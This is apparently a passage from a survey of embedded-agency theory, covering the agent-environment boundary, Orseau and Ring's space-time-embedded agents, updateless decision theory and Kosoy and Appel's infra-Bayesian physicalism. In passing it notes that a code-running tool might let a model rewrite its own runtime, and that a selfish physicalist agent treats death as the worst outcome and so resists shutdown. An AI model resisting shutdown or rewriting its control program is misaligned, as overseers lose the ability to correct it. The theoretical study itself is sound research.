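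The best boundary may also change over time. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary in living things. He takes this to support the view that minds can extend into the body and the surrounding world. A driver, for example, may reasonably treat the car as part of herself until she parks it.

Physicists have a similar freedom when they describe a quantum measurement. They have to draw a line, or "cut", between the observer and the observed system, and may put the measuring instrument on either side of it. Fields credits John von Neumann with recognising that an arbitrary cut ensures that the observer obeys the same laws as everything else. The physics of the whole doesn't depend on the cut. If a system has parts $A$ and $B$, the quantity that governs how it changes, its Hamiltonian, is

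$$H=H_A+H_B+H_{AB},$$

where $H_{AB}$ describes the interaction between the parts. Moving an object from $A$ to $B$ changes which terms describe it but leaves the total the same.

The comparison with von Neumann's cut works for a machine that already exists, because moving the boundary changes only how the machine is described. It fails for an agent that plans with a separated model, because the boundary determines which events the agent treats as its free choices. If the boundary were as arbitrary as the cut, the cleaning robot would make the same choice wherever the boundary lay. But the robot learned to avoid the radioactive room only when its damaged hardware was on the environment's side of the boundary.

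Engineers can also build a boundary into a machine. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that consist of a language model and a surrounding program, the runtime. The runtime interprets some of the model's text as commands, runs the requested tools and adds the results to the model's input. It also stores memories and determines when to stop or retry. Developers can log and restrict the percepts and actions because they are explicit symbols, but any information the model needs about its control system has to pass through the same narrow channel. Small changes in format can therefore alter the agent's behaviour or make the model look less capable than it is. The paper compares this design with services that leave action to people, and with agents that learn to do more of the control themselves and are harder to audit. But the cut it describes lies between two parts of one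 machine, so a clean interface between them doesn't separate the machine from the world. A tool that lets the model run arbitrary code might even let it rewrite the runtime.

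## Theories that place the agent inside the physics from the start

An engineer can move the boundary between an agent and its environment, but an agent that plans with a model separating the two needs a boundary somewhere. A few theorists have instead started from a universe that already contains the agent and asked what it means for such an agent to do well.

### From AIXI's value formula to bits on a tape

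*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) reaches a theory of this kind by altering AIXI's value formula in stages. It begins with Legg's version, in which the value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ is

$$V(\pi,h)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\sum_o\xi(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[r(o)+V(\pi,hao)\bigr].$$

This definition doesn't limit how long the policy may compute, so Orseau and Ring point out that a machine built to it would compute forever and never act.

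They therefore add limits, following Stuart Russell's idea of *bounded optimality*, which rates programs by how well they do on a given computer. The policy now has fixed limits on computing steps and memory for each interaction. If it doesn't finish in time, the computer sends a default action. The policy also returns the program that will run at the next step, so the agent can rewrite itself, though at this stage nothing else can rewrite it.

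Next, Orseau and Ring move the agent's code and memory into the environment. They call this agent *space-embedded*. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will run. The two are the same unless something interferes, such as radiation or a programmer. The agent no longer needs separate channels for percepts and actions, because the environment can read and write its memory directly. It can predict that people will give it new sensors or better code, which AIXI can't do even in principle.

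An environment that contains the agent's code can also reward it differently from other agents. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in all environments.

A space-embedded agent still runs on an outside computer that returns its results instantly. In the last stage, the environment runs the code as well. The policy's probabilities merge with the environment's, which leaves a single rule $\rho$ for the next state of the agent given its earlier states:

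$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best *space-time-embedded* agent is the starting program $\pi_1$ of at most $l$ bits with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$.

The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets to do. It does need the length limit $l$, since the best starting program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may grow afterwards.

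In one model, the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent at the start. The machine uses this tape like any other, so the agent is only some bits in its working memory. In another model, the environment is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and the agent is a square of cells containing a small pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside the square and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and a large enough square may have to learn about its surroundings to keep its heart alive that long.

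### An agent made of two bits

The ring of four cells shows how little the definition demands. Each value moves to the next cell at every step, and this time nobody writes anything into the ring after the start. Suppose designers may set cells 1 and 2, so that $l=2$, while cells 3 and 4 start as fair coin flips. The utility is 1 whenever cell 4 holds a 1, and the next three steps have equal weight. Cell 4 receives the starting values of cells 3, 2 and 1 in turn, so if cells 1 and 2 start as $x_1$ and $x_2$,

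$$V=\frac{0.5+x_2+x_1}{3}.$$

Two zeros score about 0.17 and two ones about 0.83, so the best agent is a pair of ones travelling around the ring. There is no bridge, and nothing overrides the law, but the pair has no percepts, beliefs or choices.

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the final model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that hiding the interaction between agent and environment makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. They also avoid the problem of an agent that reasons about itself, because their formula rates every program from outside and picks the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself.

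The theory still contains a free choice, which the designers make. The formula compares starting programs as though someone could put any of them on the tape. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the starting program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, though they note that programmers are part of the environment too. The designers must also supply $\rho$, a model of the universe that Orseau and Ring admit nobody has. So the theory puts the agent inside the physics but leaves the designers outside it, where AIXI was. Kosoy told Filan that the approach had problems and "did not really take off".

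### The updateless route

Updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance, doesn't discard the agent's own reasoning. Let $G$ be the agent's source code, $w$ a program for a whole world, $P(w)$ its prior probability and $U$ a utility over what happens in it. The agent then chooses

$$\arg\max_\pi\sum_w P(w)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(w)\mid G\text{ carries out }\pi\,\bigr].$$

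The condition applies to a program's output, not to any particular machine. If a robot and a predictor's computer both run $G$, a different output of $G$ changes both the robot's movements and the prediction. The agent doesn't need a rule that locates the robot, as long as it can work out which events depend on $G$.

In a discussion of AIXI on LessWrong in 2014, Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy suggested that UDT already handled the bridging problem. Dai had attended two workshops on decision theory and knew of nobody there who expected UDT to have trouble with it. Bensinger replied that this would be extremely good news if true, but that UDT might only restate the problem.

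Yudkowsky thought UDT might be one aspect of the bridging laws but wouldn't call it a full solution. The version he could write as an equation chose among maps from sequences of sensations to actions, so someone would still have to specify the sensations. A version by Kosoy chose among programs for an abstract robot, a universal computer with input channels. That gives the agent more freedom in how it processes its inputs, but the designer still has to specify the input channels.

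He also objected to the condition in the formula because physics may run a computation that is equivalent to the agent's but encodes its inputs differently. Choosing a map for one encoding ought to imply the matching map for the other, but this needs a module for mathematical intuition that nobody has built. UDT also doesn't specify which prior over universes to use, how to recognise equivalent computations within a universe, or how an agent can think about the world without simulating its atoms.

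Yudkowsky seems right that the formula leaves most of the work undone. It replaces the bridge with the phrase "$G$ carries out $\pi$", and we still have to determine what follows from that phrase in a given physical world. Kosoy and Appel later proposed a mathematical definition of when a physical universe runs a program. Their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also changes the agent's starting beliefs.

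### Beliefs as sets of distributions

An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns one probability to each event, but an *infra-Bayesian* agent may have a set of probability distributions, none more likely than another. It judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. Economists call uncertainty without definite probabilities *Knightian*.

Suppose an agent knows only that a lamp will light with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Leaving a shutter open loses the agent 10 points if the lamp lights and nothing otherwise, while closing it loses 6 points either way. If the agent minimizes its worst expected loss, it closes the shutter, because leaving it open could mean an expected loss of 8. An agent that averaged the range to 0.55 would leave the shutter open, because it would expect to lose only 5.5.

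If the true probability is 0.8, the averaging agent loses 8 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent never loses more than 6, whatever the true probability is within the range. This guarantee has a downside when the true probability is 0.3, because leaving the shutter open would then lose only 3 on average.

Sets also help an agent that can't describe its whole world. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy considers a sequence in which the even bits follow a rule. If a Bayesian assumes that the odd bits are fair coin flips, but only a third of them are ones, none of its hypotheses is true and it may fail to learn the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that rule without assuming anything about the odd bits. An embedded agent always faces a similar problem because it is smaller than its world.

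### Physics and programs in one hypothesis

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. The physical part is a set $\Phi$ of possible states or histories of the universe. Each hypothesis can use its own set, so one may describe the world as particles and another as fields. The computational part is a set $\Gamma$. Each element of $\Gamma$ assigns an output to every program under consideration. In one element, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 63, and in another it returns 42.

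Only one element of $\Gamma$ is correct, but the agent doesn't know which one because it hasn't run every program. Some programs never stop, but Kosoy sees no harm in assigning them imaginary outputs, because the agent will never get evidence about them.

The agent's beliefs about computations have to be connected to its beliefs about the physical world. If a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent is uncertain about both the result and the display, but knows that they will agree. Filan asked whether a designer has to specify these connections. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a simplicity prior that allows every kind of connection, and that evidence narrows them down.

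### One program and one lamp

The *bridge transform* takes a joint belief of this kind and determines which programs the universe runs. In Kosoy's informal account, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different if the program's output were different.

The smallest example has one program, whose output $\gamma$ is 0 or 1, and a world $\varphi$ that consists of a lamp. The agent assumes nothing about the output. The transform adds the set $\alpha$ of outputs compatible with the physical state. If $\alpha$ contains only the actual output, the lamp's state determines the output, and the program is running. If $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, the program isn't running.

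To test a combination of output, set and lamp, one replaces the output with any other member of $\alpha$ and keeps the lamp the same. The original hypothesis must still allow the result. The table shows this test applied in two worlds.

| | The lamp shows the output | The lamp is always off |
|---|---|---|
| What the hypothesis allows | 0 with off, 1 with on | 0 with off, 1 with off |
| Output 0, lamp off, $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ (not running) | Replacing 0 with 1 gives 1 with off, so it fails | Replacing 0 with 1 gives 1 with off, so it passes |
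| Output 0, lamp off, $\alpha=\{0\}$ (running) | There is nothing to replace, so it passes | There is nothing to replace, so it passes |

The program must be running in the world where the lamp shows the output, but it may or may not be running in the world where the lamp is always off.

The full definition applies the same test to probabilities. Let $\Xi$ be the hypothesis, a set of distributions over pairs $(\gamma,\varphi)$ whose probabilities may add up to less than one. A distribution over triples $(\gamma,\alpha,\varphi)$ belongs to the bridge transform of $\Xi$ under two conditions:

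- every triple with positive probability has $\gamma$ in $\alpha$;
- for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$, replacing each $\gamma$ with $s(\gamma)$, deleting the triples in which $s(\gamma)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then dropping $\alpha$ gives a member of $\Xi$.

Kosoy and Appel say that the definition's main justification is its pleasing mathematical properties.

One of these properties covers worlds in which the lamp is only partly informative. Suppose it lights with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.7 if the output is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.3 for a dark one, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most the total overlap, 0.5. This limit is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

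The example also shows why the agent needs sets of distributions. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian is certain that the output is 0 and that the lamp is always off. Its hypothesis rules out an output of 1, so the combination with $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ fails the test. The transform then counts the program as running, although nothing in the world depends on it. Kosoy remarks that if you ask whether the universe is running 2+2, the answer is always yes. The question makes sense only for a program whose output the agent leaves open.

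An agent with several hypotheses also has to transform each one before averaging them. If the lamp shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another, then in an equal mixture of the two it lights half the time whatever the output is. The program runs under both hypotheses, but the agent can't tell this from the mixture.

### How the agent finds itself

Suppose the program is the agent's own source code with a red room as its input. An output of 0 means the agent lifts its left hand, and an output of 1 means it lifts its right. If the universe would look different depending on the output, then the universe runs the agent's code on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

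A physicalist hypothesis needs no reading map, only the physics and its connections to programs. The agent supplies its own source code and searches each universe for it. The towel over the camera is not a problem either, because a hypothesis in which the towel changed a constant of nature would need many bits to describe the camera in physical terms.

The theory also has no writing map, because a physicalist hypothesis already describes the world for each output the code might have. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps the possibilities in which its code carries out that policy and finds the worst expected loss among them. It doesn't divide by the probability of its own action, so it avoids the undefined $0/0$ of the five-and-ten problem.

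A deterministic program has only one real output on a given input. Predictions about what the world would be like under a different output therefore depend on the prior, and no observation can check them directly. The separated model has the same limitation for actions the agent never takes.

Kosoy and Appel also differ from simple UDT in how they define which runs of its code an agent controls. Somebody could start a copy of the agent with false memories. If the agent had to choose on behalf of such copies, it could never rely on its memory, and it couldn't learn. They therefore let a policy determine the output on a history only if the universe has also run the code on every earlier part of that history. The remembered actions must also be ones that the policy would have taken, and any computer the agent used must have given correct answers. Sleep doesn't violate these conditions, because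 only the order of inputs and outputs matters. They call this definition tentative.

The number of copies of an agent makes no difference in this theory. Kosoy imagines two servers running the same AI in separate rooms, then side by side, and finally one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one. A physicalist agent therefore considers only whether the universe runs its code on a given input. Two copies with different inputs, such as one in a red room and one in a green room, still count as having different experiences.

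A physicalist agent also doesn't take its existence for granted. If a universe never runs the agent's code, its policy makes no difference there, so the agent can ignore that universe. Theories that explain how the agent came to exist, such as evolution, therefore have more influence on what it does. A Cartesian agent can't use its own existence as evidence in this way, because its hypotheses only describe what follows its actions.

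### The separated agent as a special case

A theory of embedded agents should agree with the older theory when the agent really is separate from its environment. Kosoy and Appel prove that theirs does in an important class of cases. They take the complete history of actions and percepts as the physical state and leave the agent's policy unspecified. Under the bridge transform, the universe then runs the agent's code on exactly the histories that occur, and every policy has the same loss as in the separated model.

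The proof requires that percepts depend on the policy only through the actions the agent has taken, so it doesn't cover a predictor that simulates the agent in a situation that never arises. A selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experience as its own, but a Cartesian agent would not.

The two kinds of agent would also find it hard to learn each other's view. One can rewrite a selfish physicalist's beliefs as a prior for a Cartesian agent, but the description of that prior includes the physicalist's source code. If the code takes a million bits, the Cartesian agent gives this view a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. An agent designed as a Cartesian could therefore need an enormous amount of data to become a physicalist, even though its hypotheses allow for that view. The translation in the other direction also includes the source code.

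### Goals stated in terms of computations

Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, so the agent can't state its goals in terms of those states. A rule that translated the states of every possible physics into paperclips would be another bridge rule and bring back the same problems. Kosoy and Appel instead define a loss $L(\gamma,\alpha)$ that depends on the outputs of programs and on which facts about those programs the physical world settles.

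A selfish agent cares about which inputs the universe gives to its own code. An agent that cares about others can value the programs that correspond to people, or to a whole society. A designer who wants to make an agent that wants diamonds picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. The agent then values computations that simulate this physics and contain many diamonds. The universe doesn't have to follow this theory at its most basic level.

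A simulated diamond is therefore as good as any other. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one, and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss can't differ between the two. Anyone who thinks it matters what things are made of will reject this, though she suggests others may find it liberating.

A reader of Kosoy and Appel asked what the physical states contribute if the agent discards them before calculating its loss. Kosoy replied that they matter for the choice of prior, but that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without them. The reformulated theory would still use the bridge transform, and the agent's beliefs would be entirely about programs.

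It is also unclear whether a program's "running" is an objective fact. In the example of the lamp that is always off, an agent that is uncertain of the program's output allows that the program may not be running, while an agent that is certain of the output concludes that it is. Oesterheld raised the same doubt, and the bridge transform doesn't clearly resolve it. Kosoy and Appel suggest that once an agent has learned a fact, its knowledge is part of the physical world, so other agents would have to agree that the world settles the fact. They haven't proved this agreement and leave it as an open problem.

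### The monotonicity principle

In the table, the possibility that the program is running passes the test in both worlds. This holds in general, so a physicalist agent can be sure that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. A more detailed description of the same world might always reveal further computations. For example, Kosoy tells Filan that something below the level of quantum fields might encode many suffering people.

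Because the agent prepares for the worst case, it can in effect only have goals under which running more programs is never worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. Suppose a program causes a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the agent does, the program might still be running somewhere, so the worst expected loss is always 10 and the agent has no reason to stop it.

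In the comments on the post, Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. Its losses must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both}).$$

The agent may prefer a red room to a green one, or the reverse, but it can't consider either room worse than no experience, and it can't mind experiencing both. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, which makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down. The loss function that Kosoy and Appel propose for selfish agents counts only the best-off copy. If one copy has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 9, the total loss is 2.

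A commenter objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy answered that she didn't know how the theory could represent such people. She and Appel list several responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- People aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so, and a separate theory would have to describe Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe.
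- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- An agent can never be certain that its death is final, so what looks like a preference for death might be a belief in some kind of afterlife.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

The restriction is less severe for an agent that values large computations. It can prefer that the universe run a peaceful society rather than a violent one, because these are different programs. But it can't regard the violent society as worse than nothing, or object to its existence alongside the peaceful one. Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI with such goals would rarely go badly wrong on a user's behalf. It would err if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something worse, or if it created several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. They admit they may have overlooked other failures.

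About a year after the post appeared, Kosoy reviewed it and called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. She had found no new problems and had made little progress on the open ones. The theory was still her best guess about how an agent should reason as part of the world.

### Dropping the principle

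*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) changes the bridge transform so that the agent can be sure a program isn't running. The new version, called the *conservative* bridge transform, keeps only the possibilities from the original in which $\alpha$ is as large as the test allows, plus whatever else is needed for a consistent hypothesis.

When the lamp is always off, both $\{0\}$ and $\{0,1\}$ pass the test. The conservative transform keeps $\{0,1\}$, so the program definitely isn't running. When the lamp shows the output, only $\{0\}$ passes, and the program still runs. An agent can then have a reason to prevent a computation. For instance, it might estimate how a person would respond to torture without fully simulating them.

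The post proves that the conservative transform always gives a consistent hypothesis about which computations run, and that applying it again to such a hypothesis changes nothing. But Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the largest sets and rejected it as an evasion. They wanted a more detailed description of the world to narrow the agent's beliefs without ever contradicting them, and they expected that dropping this requirement would damage learning.

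Suppose the agent describes its world only as "the lamp is off" and concludes that the program isn't running. A more detailed description then includes a chip that stores the program's output without affecting the lamp. Under this description the program is running, so the agent was certain of something false. The original transform would have left both possibilities open. The choice is therefore between agents that can never rule out a hidden computation and agents that sometimes rule one out too early. People do the latter all the time, so the conservative version seems to model them better, but nobody has shown how much learning it gives up.

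The 2025 post also argues that the theory's success with many problems at once, including unobserved rewards and the agent's own origins, is evidence that it captures something deep. This would be more convincing if physicalism accounted for all of that success. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy attributes much of the progress on logical uncertainty, counterfactuals and self-improvement to infra-Bayesianism itself, combined with a computer on which the agent can run experiments. She thinks physicalism matters mainly for questions about priors, copies and bridge rules.

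### Computing with the theory

With $n$ programs that each return 0 or 1, there are $2^n$ ways to assign outputs, and so $2^{2^n}$ possible sets $\alpha$ of assignments. One program gives 4 sets, five give about 4.3 billion, and ten give about $10^{308}$. An algorithm might not have to list them all, but Kosoy and Appel leave open how hard the transform is to compute. Kosoy compares finding a good policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the difficulty ranges from manageable to impossible depending on the prior.

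AIXI has no physicalist counterpart, because a physicalist agent must search each universe for its own source code, and an uncomputable agent like AIXI has no source code. Kosoy and Appel expected that computable agents could reach any finite level on their measure of physicalist intelligence by looking up their own code and searching for a good policy by brute force, but they had not proved this. Most of their theorems cover only finite sets of programs and physical states.

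Quantum mechanics causes a further difficulty, because the theory describes the universe by a set of definite states, while quantum mechanics doesn't assign definite values to every measurable quantity at once. Kosoy told Filan that she had a construction in which the universe measures all these quantities. The values of each quantity have the usual quantum probabilities, and the agent assumes nothing about the correlations between quantities. She believed that the bridge transform would then reproduce the normal predictions of quantum mechanics, but she had worked out the details only for simple cases.

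The theory's main promise was faster learning. A Cartesian agent has to learn a long bridge rule, and the time this takes can grow much faster than the rule's length. A six-digit password, for example, takes only about 20 bits to describe, but an agent that can only guess may need a million attempts. A physicalist agent has no bridge rule to learn, but Kosoy and Appel did not prove that it learns faster. Kosoy describes a simple guarantee that if some experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in with almost no loss, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. An embedded agent can't count on having such an experiment, since the wrong experiment may destroy it.
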